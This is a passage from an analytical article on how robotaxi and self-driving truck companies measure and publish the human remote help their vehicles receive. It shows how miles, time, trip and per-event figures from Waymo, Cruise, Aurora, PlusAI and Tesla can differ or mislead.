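Waymo told city supervisors in March that it had improved its ability to add people during major incidents, but it could not say how many. When one supervisor asked about its reliance on workers in the Philippines, Waymo's director of product management replied that their location had made no difference during the power cut. This is plausible, because cars were waiting minutes for a free worker and the extra network delay was a fraction of a second. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings argued that regulators need to govern how companies use remote help. California already had a law on one part of this. Since July 2026, companies have had to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds, but that standard does not cover requests from the cars.

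Extra workers help only if they start before the queue has built up. Waymo therefore added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are in real time. If they are too busy, it can bring in more, move sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. An operator also has to reduce its fleet early, because cars already on the road still have to get through the same junctions to reach a depot. In San Francisco, the city's reports peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

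*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that gridlock in San Francisco over the July 2026 holiday left Waymo cars idling until their batteries ran out, and that they blocked traffic for hours. Remote assistants cannot move a car with a flat battery, so the limit in that case was the number of people who could drive out to the cars.

The second was a storm that flooded San Francisco streets on 18 November 2026. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m. and said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Acting early may well have limited the number of stuck cars, but an earthquake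 or a substation fire, unlike a storm, would give Waymo no time to take cars off the road first.

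## What the published percentages count

A staffing ratio limits how much help a fleet can receive. Some companies have also published how much help their vehicles actually receive, usually as a percentage. The same driving record can produce very different percentages.

Suppose a truck with a safety driver makes a 250-mile trip in five hours. It drives itself except through five miles of roadworks, where the safety driver takes the wheel for 12 minutes. The company could describe the trip in any of these ways:

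- The *autonomous share of miles* is the miles driven without whatever the company counts as human help, divided by all the miles in its sample. Here that is 245 out of 250, or 98%.
- The autonomous share of time is the same calculation in minutes. The truck drove itself for 288 minutes out of 300, or 96%.
- The share of trips without help includes a trip only if nobody helped at any point, so this trip scores zero.
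- Miles per event is the distance divided by the number of times somebody helped, which gives 250 miles.

All four figures are accurate. The share of miles is especially likely to miss remote help, because vehicles usually stop before they receive it. If the truck had instead waited at the roadworks for 12 minutes until a remote assistant drew it a path, no human would have driven any distance, and the company could have reported 100%.

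To interpret a published figure, we need to know what the company counts as help, which miles it includes, and who was on board.

### The 1995 drive across the United States

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that mostly steered itself. It did so for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, according to *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015). The team had built the vehicle and its software in about four months for under $20,000.

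A camera below the rear-view mirror filmed lane markings, kerbs, oil spots and ruts in snow. A program called RALPH used the images to work out where the road went, and a motor turned the steering wheel. The computer controlled only the steering, and the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to *Navlab 5*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. They also had to take the wheel at times because of low sun, shadows or new road surfaces without lane markings, according to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015).

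The famous 98% is the share of miles on which the system did the steering. A person braked and accelerated for all 2,849 miles, so none were driven without a human driver. Under SAE's later standard, a system that steers while a person controls the speed is Level 1.

That November, a German car called VaMP controlled both its steering and speed on a trip of more than 1,600 km from Munich to Odense in Denmark. According to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the car's longest stretch without interruption was about 160 km. The safety driver triggered lane changes and watched for distant obstacles at the top speed of 180 km/h. The American minivan went almost three times as far but automated less of the driving task, so a single percentage for each vehicle would not show which was closer to driving alone.

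The headline figure then rose by less than one percentage point in twenty years. In 2015, a car that the supplier Delphi had fitted out did 99% of the driving on a 3,400-mile trip from San Francisco to New York, Carnegie Mellon University reports. Cars of that generation used detailed computerised maps that did not exist in 1995, but a share of miles on long highway trips has little room to rise once it is in the high nineties.

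Automating the remaining distance took until about the start of 2026. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes a customer, David Moss, travelling more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina with no interventions. The Drive's *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* reports that another Tesla made that trip a few weeks later, also with no interventions.

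Koopman sums up this history by saying that self-driving was 98% handled thirty years ago, and that the last 2% took until early 2026 for even one cross-country drive. The point about the slow finish is good, but far more than 2% of the work remained in 1995, because the minivan's computer did none of the braking or accelerating.

Even the 100% drives do not demonstrate unsupervised operation, because a driver was supervising Tesla's Level 2 system in both cars. The drives are also selected examples, since many owners make long trips with the system switched on and the flawless crossings are the ones that get publicity. Moss's southern route also avoided the north-east in winter, as The Drive points out.

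### Cruise's share of time

In November 2023, a month after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the New York Times reported that workers intervened to help the company's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. It also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the internet forum Hacker News that people were remotely assisting the cars 2–4% of the time on average, "in complex urban environments".

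Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces Vogt's comments and the company's follow-up. Vogt objected more to the newspaper's word "intervened" than to its numbers. By his account, the figure counted requests, meaning how often a car started a remote session. The car resolved many of these itself before a person looked, and many others were quick confirmations that it could go ahead, so the number of interventions must have been lower. A spokesperson later gave the distance between sessions as four to five miles.

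This sample is more relevant to driverless service than the cross-country drives because it comes from driverless operation on city streets. The figure is harder to interpret, though, because Cruise never published a definition of a session precise enough to show when one began. If a session began when the car sent its request, the 2–4% includes time when the car was waiting or resolving the problem alone, and overstates how much human attention it received.

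Cruise also said that workers answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. That seems hard to reconcile with Vogt's statement that the cars resolved many requests before anyone looked, since the cars would nearly always have had three seconds or less. Perhaps the cars sent requests very early, or perhaps "answered" meant that a worker had connected but not yet studied the scene. The three-second figure is a response time, although one Slashdot commenter took it to be the average length of an intervention.

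Journalists also had trouble with the share of time. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* said the assistance centre was "helping out pretty much all the time", and also quoted the 2–4%. Both could be true, since the 2–4% applies to a single car rather than the whole centre. If 300 cars were on the road (an invented number) and each was in a session 3% of the time, the centre would be handling nine sessions at a time on average.

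The staffing figures are easier to reconcile. Vogt believed that the 1.5 workers per vehicle included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars, while Cruise's figure of one remote assistant per 15 to 20 cars covered only assistants on duty. Staffing one post around the clock takes a little over four full-time workers, so Cruise would have needed 0.2 to 0.3 remote assistants on the payroll per car, about a sixth of the 1.5. Vogt added that Cruise was deliberately overstaffed so that its small fleet could handle bursts of requests.

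*Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that frequent requests for help are "not about safety" and do not make the business unviable. That is mostly right as a description of what these figures measure. Vogt's defence was about cost: he said 2–4% was already so low that reducing it would gain little. The crash that led Cruise to ground its fleet would have barely changed any of these numbers, because the worst of it was over before anyone could have helped.

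### Aurora's indicator leaves out remote help

Aurora reported a measure called the Autonomy Performance Indicator (API) to its shareholders. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) defines it as a percentage of "commercially-representative" miles on the route between Dallas and Houston. The miles that count towards the score are:

- miles that needed no support from a vehicle operator in the truck or from anyone else on site
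- miles the truck drove autonomously *with* input from remote staff
- miles on which someone on site did help, but Aurora's later analysis, including simulation, found that the truck had not needed it.

So remote help never lowers the score, and on-site help lowers it only if Aurora decides that the help was necessary.

In MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, described a truck in Houston approaching a junction where a police motorcyclist was directing traffic for a funeral procession. The truck slowed and sent a request for help. Within seconds, a remote specialist saw that the officer was blocking only the cross traffic and confirmed that the truck should proceed. The truck never had to stop, which is unusual for remote assistance. Under Aurora's definition, every mile of that trip could still count as autonomous, although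 a person had interpreted the scene.

Aurora has a commercial reason for separating on-site support from remote help. On-site support is the most expensive kind, because somebody has to be in the truck or travel to it. A remote specialist costs much less per truck, and Aurora's *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) forecast at least ten trucks per specialist by the end of 2025. The indicator is a sensible measure of how often Aurora would have to send someone out, but a poor one of how often the truck needs human judgement.

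The third rule is harder to assess. Safety drivers should take over early when they are unsure, and penalising every takeover would discourage caution. But Aurora itself decides which takeovers to count, using its own simulations, and the letters do not show how many miles it has added back to the score this way.

Aurora expects the overall figure never to reach 100%, since some trucks will always need a person on site, for example when a tyre goes flat. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes such problems as beyond the product's driving capability. The shortfall therefore includes both driving problems and problems unrelated to driving, and the published totals do not separate them.

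By the end of 2023 Aurora's overall score was 99%, and the company began focusing on the share of loads that needed no on-site support, which it calls "100% API loads". That share was 80% in the third quarter of 2024, up five percentage points from the previous quarter, and Aurora was aiming for about 90% by the time it launched driverless service.

The figure for the following quarter was 79%. Aurora blamed a software fault in the first two weeks and said the share was 88% without those weeks. If the loads were spread evenly over the quarter, only about 30% of those hauled during the fault went without on-site support. The 88% gives a fair idea of how the repaired software performed, but the 79% is a better measure of the service over a whole quarter, because software faults are part of running it. MarketBeat's AI-generated summary of the earnings call omits the exclusion and presents 88%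 as the result for all fourth-quarter loads.

Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) again reports 88% across all software versions, and 95% for loads running the version Aurora had chosen for launch. Vehicle operators supervised the loads behind all these percentages, because driverless service didn't begin until 27 April 2025. The sample also changed in the third quarter of 2024, when Aurora retired trucks with older development hardware and excluded their loads.

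The definition does not mention the observer who returned to the driver's seat soon after launch at Paccar's request. An observer who only sits there gives no support, so the indicator would be the same as if the cab were empty. Aurora's mileage count also does not distinguish between the two. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 250,000 "driverless miles" by January 2026 and describes a future fleet that will run "without a partner-requested observer", so most of those miles probably had someone in the driver's seat.

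That letter gives no value for the indicator, although the figure would be more informative after launch than before it. With no operator on board to take over, each case of on-site support would involve a truck that somebody actually had to rescue, and Aurora would rely less on simulations to decide which cases counted.

### PlusAI's miles and trips

PlusAI, which develops software for driverless trucks, publishes a share of miles and a share of trips side by side. PlusAI (2025) announced these results in July 2025:

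| Measure | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Target for launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Miles Percentage | 97% | 98% | None given |
| Remote Assistance Free Trips | 69% | 76% | More than 90% |

The first measure is the share of distance on a specified route that the SuperDrive system completes without intervention from a remote operator or a safety driver on board. The second, Remote Assistance Free Trips, is the share of autonomous trips on a specified commercial route with no such intervention between departure and arrival. Its name mentions only remote assistance, but an intervention by the safety driver also disqualifies a trip. PlusAI does not plan to launch commercially until 2027, so its trucks presumably had safety drivers on board.

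These definitions are stricter than Aurora's. The trip past the funeral procession could score 100% at Aurora, but at PlusAI it would probably not count as a trip without assistance. This is uncertain because PlusAI also describes such help as human assistance "to control the vehicle", and confirming that the road is open may not qualify. Both companies set a launch target of around 90%, but PlusAI's would be considerably harder to meet on the same route with the same truck.

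The share of miles is also ambiguous. PlusAI divides by the distance "driven by SuperDrive", which may leave out stretches that a person was scheduled to drive, such as the streets between a depot and the highway. PlusAI also does not specify how much distance it subtracts from the autonomous total for an intervention. If a remote operator helps a stationary truck, the company could subtract a few metres, a mile or nothing.

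Rounding also makes the share of miles an imprecise measure of progress. A rise from 97% to 98% means that the other miles fell from about 3% to about 2%, but because the figures are rounded to whole numbers, the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to more than half. The share of trips with an intervention fell from 31% to 24%, a reduction of roughly a fifth to a quarter even allowing for rounding. This is much better evidence that PlusAI's trucks had improved.

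PlusAI wrote in 2025 that it intended to report these measures regularly once it became a public company.

### Tesla's mile counts

Tesla publishes a running total of miles, which had passed 12 billion by July 2026. The Road to Autonomy's *Not All Miles Are Created Equal* describes these as miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged. The total shows how much people use the system, which is useful for judging Tesla's supply of data. It does not show how often the customers at the wheel stepped in, and without a denominator it cannot show what share of driving the system could manage alone.

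The Road to Autonomy praises the live counter and recommends that every company publish one, with separate totals for supervised and unsupervised miles. It defines a mile as unsupervised only if there is no safety driver, no observer in the front passenger seat and, for trucks, nobody in the cab. Under that definition, Aurora's miles with an observer would move to the supervised total. The robotaxi totals that Tesla has announced since then would need clearer definitions before they could be classified as either.

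Separate totals would be an improvement, but the proposed test is too broad. It also treats a vehicle as supervised if it has a human "who is capable of taking control". Read literally, it would classify Tesla's whole robotaxi service as supervised, because Tesla's remote workers can take control of a robotaxi at low speed. A better test would be whether anyone, on board or remote, is watching continuously in order to take over.

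### The figures side by side

| Figure | Type | What counts as human help | Sample | Who was on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, 1995: 98.2% | Share of miles | Taking the wheel; working the throttle and brake does not count | One trip, planned mainly around interstate highways | Two researchers, who controlled the speed |
| Cruise, 2023: 2–4% | Share of time *with* help | An open remote session, perhaps including time before a worker looks | Driverless operation on city streets | No driver |
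| Cruise, 2023: every 4–5 miles | Miles per event | Any remote session, even one the car resolves itself | Driverless operation on city streets | No driver |
| Aurora, end of 2023: 99% | Share of miles | On-site support that Aurora judges necessary; remote help does not count | Commercially representative miles, Dallas–Houston | Vehicle operators |
| Aurora, early 2025: 88%, or 95% on launch software | Share of loads | On-site support that Aurora judges necessary; remote help does not count | Commercial loads, Dallas–Houston | Vehicle operators |
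| PlusAI, first half of 2025: 98% | Share of miles | Intervention by a remote operator or safety driver | A specified route | Presumably safety drivers |
| PlusAI, first half of 2025: 76% | Share of trips | Intervention by a remote operator or safety driver | Autonomous trips on a specified commercial route | Presumably safety drivers |
| Tesla, July 2026: 12 billion miles | Total | Not measured | All miles with the supervised system engaged | A customer at the wheel |

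Three of these figures are shares of miles, at 98% or 99%, but they measure different things. One describes a computer that only steered, and the other two describe trucks, with remote help counted for only one of them. Ranking the companies by their percentages would therefore be a mistake. Even the two Cruise figures, which cover the same fleet and period, look alarming or reassuring depending on which one a newspaper prints.

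### The case for publishing them anyway

The figures are much more useful for comparing a company with its own past. If the route, the definition and the kind of load stay the same, a rising percentage is decent evidence that the vehicles need less of the kind of help the company counts. Aurora's share of loads without on-site support went from 75% to 80%, 79% and then 88% over four quarters. The software fault also showed up clearly in the figure, which suggests the figure responds to real changes in performance.

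Aurora deserves some credit for naming its target before launch and then publishing a quarterly result that fell well short of it. PlusAI likewise published its unimpressive 69% alongside its 97%, when it could have published only the higher number. Both companies treat these measures as distinct from safety, which they track with separate scores for how complete their safety arguments are. Investors still have good reason to care about the percentages, because even a safe truck may never be profitable if it needs rescuing on every fifth trip.

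The comparison with the past is no longer valid when the driving changes. Urmson himself raised this objection to the industry's habit of counting test miles and disengagements, asking in *Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020) whether 100 million miles on flat, dry, empty roads were comparable to 100 miles in a city like Pittsburgh. Aurora's policy also used to require operators to take over before every unprotected left turn, until the software had learned to make the turn. A rule like that can lower a company's percentage even if the system makes no mistakes, and dropping the rule can raise it.

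Aurora later promoted a percentage of its own, which might look inconsistent, but restricting it to one route answers much of the objection. That restriction helps less as the company expands. Aurora says bad weather of all kinds kept its driverless trucks in Texas off the road about 40% of the time in 2025, so letting the trucks drive in rain and wind adds harder miles to the sample. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes new supervised tests at weigh stations and truck stops. A company that takes on such work could see its percentage fall while its trucks become more capable, so it should report old and new routes separately.

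Using the figures as targets is also risky. Koopman warns that measuring how often a robotaxi asks for help harms safety if it creates pressure to keep requests down, since a developer could do that by making the vehicle slower to ask.

Aurora's decision to leave remote help out of its indicator makes the trucks look better to outsiders, but it seems more defensible given that a truck can ask for help with a funeral procession without lowering the figure. PlusAI's share of trips made without remote help gives outsiders a better measure of how much the trucks depend on people. Because each request can lower that share, though, engineers have an incentive to suppress requests that the trucks should send.

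## Why a high percentage can hide frequent help

A truck that covers 99% of its miles without human help might get help every five miles or every five hundred. The percentage depends on both how often people help and how far the truck drives each time they help, so readers can't calculate either number from the percentage alone.

### Events and distance

Call each occasion on which somebody helps a vehicle an *event*. The number of events times the average distance driven under help gives the total distance driven under help, so:

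autonomous share of miles = 1 − (events per mile × miles driven under help per event)

The 250-mile truck trip had one event, which lasted for the five miles of roadworks, and 1 − (1/250 × 5) is 98%. Many other combinations of event frequency and length also give 98%. The table shows the average distance between events for three shares.

| Miles driven under help per event | Miles between events at 98% | At 99% | At 99.8% |
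|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 250 | 500 | 2,500 |

An event of 0.05 miles, or about 80 metres, might be a safety driver steering around a double-parked van.

Help given while a vehicle is stationary doesn't reduce the percentage of miles driven autonomously, so a robotaxi could score 100% even if it stopped at every junction and needed a remote assistant to tell it whether to go. A company could correct for this by subtracting a fixed distance, such as a mile, from the autonomous total each time a vehicle gets help.

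The share of miles driven autonomously can also rise when safety drivers take over just as often as before. If they hand back control after half a mile instead of a mile, a truck with one takeover every 100 miles goes from 99% to 99.5%.

### From miles to seconds

According to Cruise's figures from 2023, its cars had a remote help session every four to five miles and were in sessions 2–4% of the time. At an assumed average speed of 12 mph, including stops, a car takes 1,350 seconds to cover 4.5 miles, so a session taking 3% of that time would last about 40 seconds. At the same speed, the ends of Cruise's ranges give 24 to 60 seconds. Changing the assumed speed has about as much effect, giving 61 seconds at 8 mph and 27 seconds at 18 mph. Part of each session may have passed before a worker looked.

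Cruise could also have used the same record to calculate the share of miles driven without remote help. That share would have been 100% if its cars stood still throughout every session, and 97% if they kept moving at their average speed.

### From trips to events

The share of trips without help needs a different conversion, because a trip with four help events counts the same as a trip with one. If events are independent, the chance of a trip with no events is e^(−m), where m is the average number of events per trip. In the first half of 2025, 76% of PlusAI's trips were completed without help, so m = −ln(0.76), or 0.27 events per trip. Assuming 200-mile trips, that is one event per 730 miles.

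Without the assumption of independence, the 76% gives only an upper limit on the average distance between events. At least 24 trips in every 100 had an event, so that average was at most about 830 miles. If each of those trips had three events, the average was about 280 miles.

The length of the trip affects the result even more. A truck that needs help once every 730 miles on average, with each event independent of the others, would complete 93% of its 50-mile trips without help, but only 25% of its 1,000-mile trips. In 2025, Aurora opened a route of just over 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, where a truck that needs help infrequently per mile could still complete a low percentage of trips without it. A company could also meet a 90% target by making shorter trips.

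PlusAI's newer figures show how far the two measures can diverge. PlusAI (2026) reports that 99.8% of miles and 85.2% of trips were completed without help in the first half of 2026. A year earlier, the figures were 98.6% and 76.2%, according to *PlusAI reports improved KPIs ahead of 2027 commercial launch*. (PlusAI originally published 98% and 76%, apparently by dropping the decimals.) The share of miles with help therefore fell by six-sevenths, from 1.4% to 0.2%, while the share of trips with help fell by less than two-fifths, from 23.8% to 14.8%.

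If trips stayed the same length and events were independent, events became about 41% rarer and the distance driven under help in each event fell by about three-quarters. Most of the gain in the share of miles driven without help would then have come from shorter stretches of help. One possible reason is that PlusAI's new software can handle construction zones, where a safety driver might previously have driven for miles.

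This comparison is reliable only if PlusAI used the same definitions in both years. The 2025 rule also disqualified trips on which a safety driver intervened, but the 2026 announcement mentions only remote operators. PlusAI may have just shortened the wording, but if it changed the rule, part of the rise from 76.2% to 85.2% could come from trips that would have failed under the 2025 rule.

### Which miles to divide by

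Robotaxis drive many miles without passengers. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim used Waymo's reports to California's regulator to study 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips from August 2023 to December 2025. A passenger was on board for only 53.6% of the miles. For the rest, the cars were driving to a pick-up, repositioning or waiting for a booking.

Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles with the same split between passenger and empty miles, and people help during 1,000 of them, always with a passenger on board. The autonomous share is 99% of all miles but 98.1% of passenger miles, so passengers experience almost twice as much help per mile as the fleet average. If all the help came on empty miles, the autonomous share of passenger miles would be 100%.

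Neither extreme is likely, but there are reasons to expect some difference. Picking up and dropping off passengers brings cars to crowded kerbs, while an empty car can take a slower, easier route without delaying a passenger.

The split between passenger and empty miles also changes over time. The share of miles with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month that Abdelhalim studied to 55–57% from mid-2025. If people had helped on 2% of passenger miles throughout and never on empty ones, the autonomous share of all miles would have fallen from 99.3% to 98.9%. That fall would have come from the larger share of passenger miles, not from worse driving.

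The same data help to show what a share of miles might mean for a customer. Abdelhalim's totals average 6.3 miles per trip, including 3.4 with a passenger. If two fleets both score 99%, but one gets help every five miles and the other every 100, about half of the first fleet's passengers will be in the car during at least one event, compared with about 3% of the second's. This assumes that events are independent and equally common with and without a passenger. Neither fleet's figures are Waymo's.

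Totals have a similar problem. Kothari points out that Tesla's ten million "autonomous" miles may include test driving from before its paid rides began. That driving could have been easier or harder than driving on paid rides.

### Easy miles and hard miles

A truck that drives ten miles through a city and then 190 miles on a freeway might need help for only one mile, in the city. It would drive 99.5% of the whole trip without help, but only 90% of the city miles. Someone who wants to know whether the truck could make deliveries in the city needs the 90% figure.

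A changing mix of roads can even reverse a trend. In this invented example, the fleet gets worse on both kinds of road while its overall share rises:

| | City streets | Freeways | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, year 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Autonomous share, year 1 | 96% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Miles, year 2 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Autonomous share, year 2 | 95% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

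The overall share rises, even though the share on each kind of road falls, because the fleet moved most of its driving to freeways. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Publishing separate figures for the two kinds of road would show the decline, as would calculating the overall share with a fixed mix of roads. With year 1's mix, the year 2 results average 97.3%, down from 97.9%.

People in the industry have known for years that easy miles can make the statistics look better. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes miles on empty roads as "low value" driving that is easy to accumulate. Urmson makes the same point about uncongested freeways in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*, though he considers distance probably the most useful of the common measures. According to Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*,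 Bryant Walker Smith told The Verge that to look better in the statistics, he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do his real testing elsewhere.

Some parts of freeway driving are still hard for driverless cars, as Waymo's trouble with closed lanes shows. But those failures might not have lowered the percentage of driving counted as autonomous, because cars that drive into a work zone without requesting help are still driving themselves.

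### Help that comes in clusters

Averages also hide how unevenly help is spread. In the last quarter of 2023, Aurora's indicator stood at 99% of miles, but only 62% of loads on the Dallas–Houston route went without on-site support, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024). The other 38% needed someone on site, and some of the 62% may have had remote help, which the indicator does not count.

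Judging by the figures in the letter, most of the supported miles were probably on about one load in eight. Aurora was hauling about 100 loads and driving about 25,000 miles a week, or 250 miles per load, so 1% of an average load's distance was 2.5 miles. About 26% of loads had support for 1% or less of their distance, and another 12% had it for more than 1%. If the rounded 99% was exact, loads in the 12% group averaged at least 15 miles of support each.

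That pattern could mean that the software failed for miles at a time in a few situations, such as long roadworks. It could also mean that a faulty truck or software version performed badly for a week. Each problem would need a different fix, and the 99% doesn't show which was needed.

A fleet also needs more remote workers if its requests for help tend to arrive together, as the San Francisco power cut showed. Two fleets with the same number of requests per mile can therefore need very different numbers of workers.

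*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) applies this idea to driverless taxis, modelling calls for help as arriving in groups. It compares the number of remote operators with both the size of a group and the size of the fleet. The result depends on the accuracy of its estimate of how often cars need help, which is based on how often automated driving switched off in Cruise's test cars in San Francisco in 2018. Safety drivers could take over those cars without being asked, so the figure is a rough estimate of how many calls a remote centre would receive.

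### Danger, and failures without a request

If a safety driver grabs the wheel for three seconds at 65 mph to prevent a crash, the truck covers about 0.05 miles in that time. Another safety driver might take over for five miles of roadworks as a precaution, though the truck might have managed alone. The precaution lowers the percentage of miles driven autonomously about a hundred times as much as preventing the crash does.

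Miles per event would count the two takeovers equally, which is better but still doesn't show how dangerous each situation was. Under California's reporting rules, switching off automated driving during a test is a *disengagement*. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that critics fault miles per disengagement for leaving out the severity of what the safety driver prevented.

A company can estimate that severity by simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving. Waymo simulated what would have happened if its safety drivers had not disengaged the automated system, and reported the simulated contacts with other road users alongside the real ones. The results depend on how the simulated road users react, and Waymo ran the simulations itself. Still, the collisions that safety drivers may have prevented are far more relevant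 to deciding whether to remove those drivers than the distance they drove.

Even that method covers only cases where a person stepped in. If a vehicle misreads a scene, sends no request and drives on, its miles count as autonomous. Suppose a vehicle needs help ten times in 1,000 miles, for a mile each time. If it requests help every time, its autonomous share is 99%. If it recognises the problem only half the time, its share rises to 99.5%, even though its judgement is worse.

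Removing safety drivers can have the same effect. Suppose a test fleet has ten interventions per 1,000 miles, again lasting a mile each, and that the vehicles requested six while the safety drivers noticed the other four. Without safety drivers, the company would record only the six. The autonomous share would rise from 99% to 99.4% with identical software, and nobody would be there to deal with the other four problems. In practice the rise should be smaller, since a responsible company removes safety drivers only once they seldom have to intervene. But a rise in the share when they are removed is not evidence of better driving.

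*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) raises a related objection to measuring safety by the disengagement rate. The rate depends partly on how well safety drivers supervise, and their ability to do so changes in complicated ways as the automation improves. A fall in disengagements could therefore mean that the system makes fewer mistakes or that the drivers catch fewer of them.

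Sometimes a bystander is the first to notice a problem. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that in many of the incidents it reviewed, first responders had to get remote help for a vehicle or disable its automated driving themselves. A log of the vehicle's own requests could miss these cases. A percentage based on miles would miss them too, because a stopped car adds no miles, even if it blocks a fire engine for half an hour.

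### What a target rewards

Companies set the threshold of doubt at which a vehicle requests help. Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 doubtful situations and its software would handle 980 of them correctly by itself. With a low threshold, the vehicles request help in 300, including 18 of the 20 they would get wrong. With a higher threshold, they request help in 100, including 12 of the 20. If the remote workers always answer correctly, raising the threshold cuts requests by two-thirds but increases uncorrected mistakes from two to eight.

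Koopman's warning about pressure to keep help requests down is hard to dismiss, because that pressure could produce the same fall in requests as a real improvement in the software. A manager who sees only the number of requests would be pleased in either case. The pressure need not involve dishonesty. For example, an engineer might remove requests that look unnecessary and be right about most of them.

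Companies can also reduce disengagements by choosing easier driving. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, who wrote that companies "carefully curate demo routes", avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and restrict manoeuvres and pick-up points to keep disengagements down. The law firm Fenwick says some people in the industry have accused competitors of making their test miles easier over time to appear to be making progress. It also argues that reporting disengagements discourages tests that need many of them, even when those tests are safe and useful.

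These accusations come from interested parties. Cruise tested on San Francisco's busy streets, so Vogt had a reason to discount other companies' easier miles, and neither he nor Fenwick identifies a company that cheated. Companies also have a good reason not to fool themselves, since they pay to rescue a stuck truck whatever their percentage is. But they still have an incentive to inflate the percentage, and it is strongest just before a launch or a sale of shares, when outsiders are looking at the figure and the company has not yet had to pay for the rescues.

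Disengagement rates can fall without anyone intending it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the lowest disengagement rate of any company in California fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. But it warns that such rates can fall because safety drivers come to trust a vehicle more, even if the system hasn't changed.

Reading the measure alongside another that moves in the opposite direction can partly remedy this. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* points out that safety drivers who disengage readily tend to lower miles per disengagement and raise miles per collision. Similarly, if a driverless fleet requested help less often because it was set to take more risks, its rate of collisions and traffic violations should eventually rise. However, collisions are rare, so a small fleet might take years to show the difference.

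### When a rising share does show progress

Most of these distortions disappear if a company compares its results only with its own earlier results under the same conditions. In an article on HackerNoon, the truck developer Starsky argued that it could make sense of its own disengagements because it knew when and how they happened. It might have several in a week on a difficult new highway and none the next week on a familiar one, and outsiders who saw only the totals would wrongly infer progress. Comparing weeks on the same route avoids this mistake.

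The formula supports this argument. If the distance driven under help per event stays constant, halving the shortfall from 100% means halving the number of events per mile. For a rise in the share to be good evidence that the software needs less help, the following should hold:

- The vehicles drive the same roads at similar hours, in similar weather and with similar loads. For a share of trips, the trips also stay the same length.
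- The company counts the same kinds of help and subtracts the same distance for each.
- The vehicles request help at the same level of doubt, and safety drivers are as ready to take over as before.
- The sample is large enough for the change to be more than chance.
- A separate record, such as collisions and traffic violations, gives no sign that failures without a request have become more common.

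Aurora's figures meet the first two conditions fairly well. Aurora's *First Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) reports that the share of loads without on-site support rose from 62% to 75% in one quarter, on the same route and with the same definition. Aurora added a new type of trailer to the sample that quarter, but this seems more likely to lower the result than to raise it by 13 points. The overall share of miles had already reached 99%, so it could hardly show this improvement. Aurora's letters don't show whether its safety drivers became slower to take over.

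PlusAI's rise is harder to judge. Its share of trips without help went from 76.2% to 79% in the second half of 2025. If trips are independent, PlusAI would need about 1,700 in each half-year to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The larger rise to 85.2% over the full year would need only about 150, which one truck could make at one a day. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise.

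It is more plausible that the driving changed. In the first half of 2026, PlusAI began a commercial trial on Interstate 35 in Texas and released software that can drive at night. If the newer sample includes night trips, the rise may understate how much the software improved, while shorter trips would make it overstate the improvement. PlusAI's announcement does not give the number of trips, their average length or how many were at night.

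## What companies must report and what they withhold

No federal rule requires PlusAI to publish anything about human help, so it can leave out the number of its trips. Most companies publish far less than PlusAI does. Critics accuse the industry of hiding the people who help its vehicles remotely, and whether that is fair depends on which facts about those people the critics mean.

### What was already public

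The companies had discussed remote assistance publicly before Senator Edward J. Markey opened his investigation in 2026. According to Interiano, Aurora has done so since 2019 and briefed Markey's staff on the subject in October 2025, four months before the investigation. The industry consortium published its definitions in 2023. In 2024, Waymo published an explanation with videos, and Zoox described the work in a safety report. Markey's office describes remote assistants as "largely unknown to the public" before the investigation, which is probably true of most passengers.

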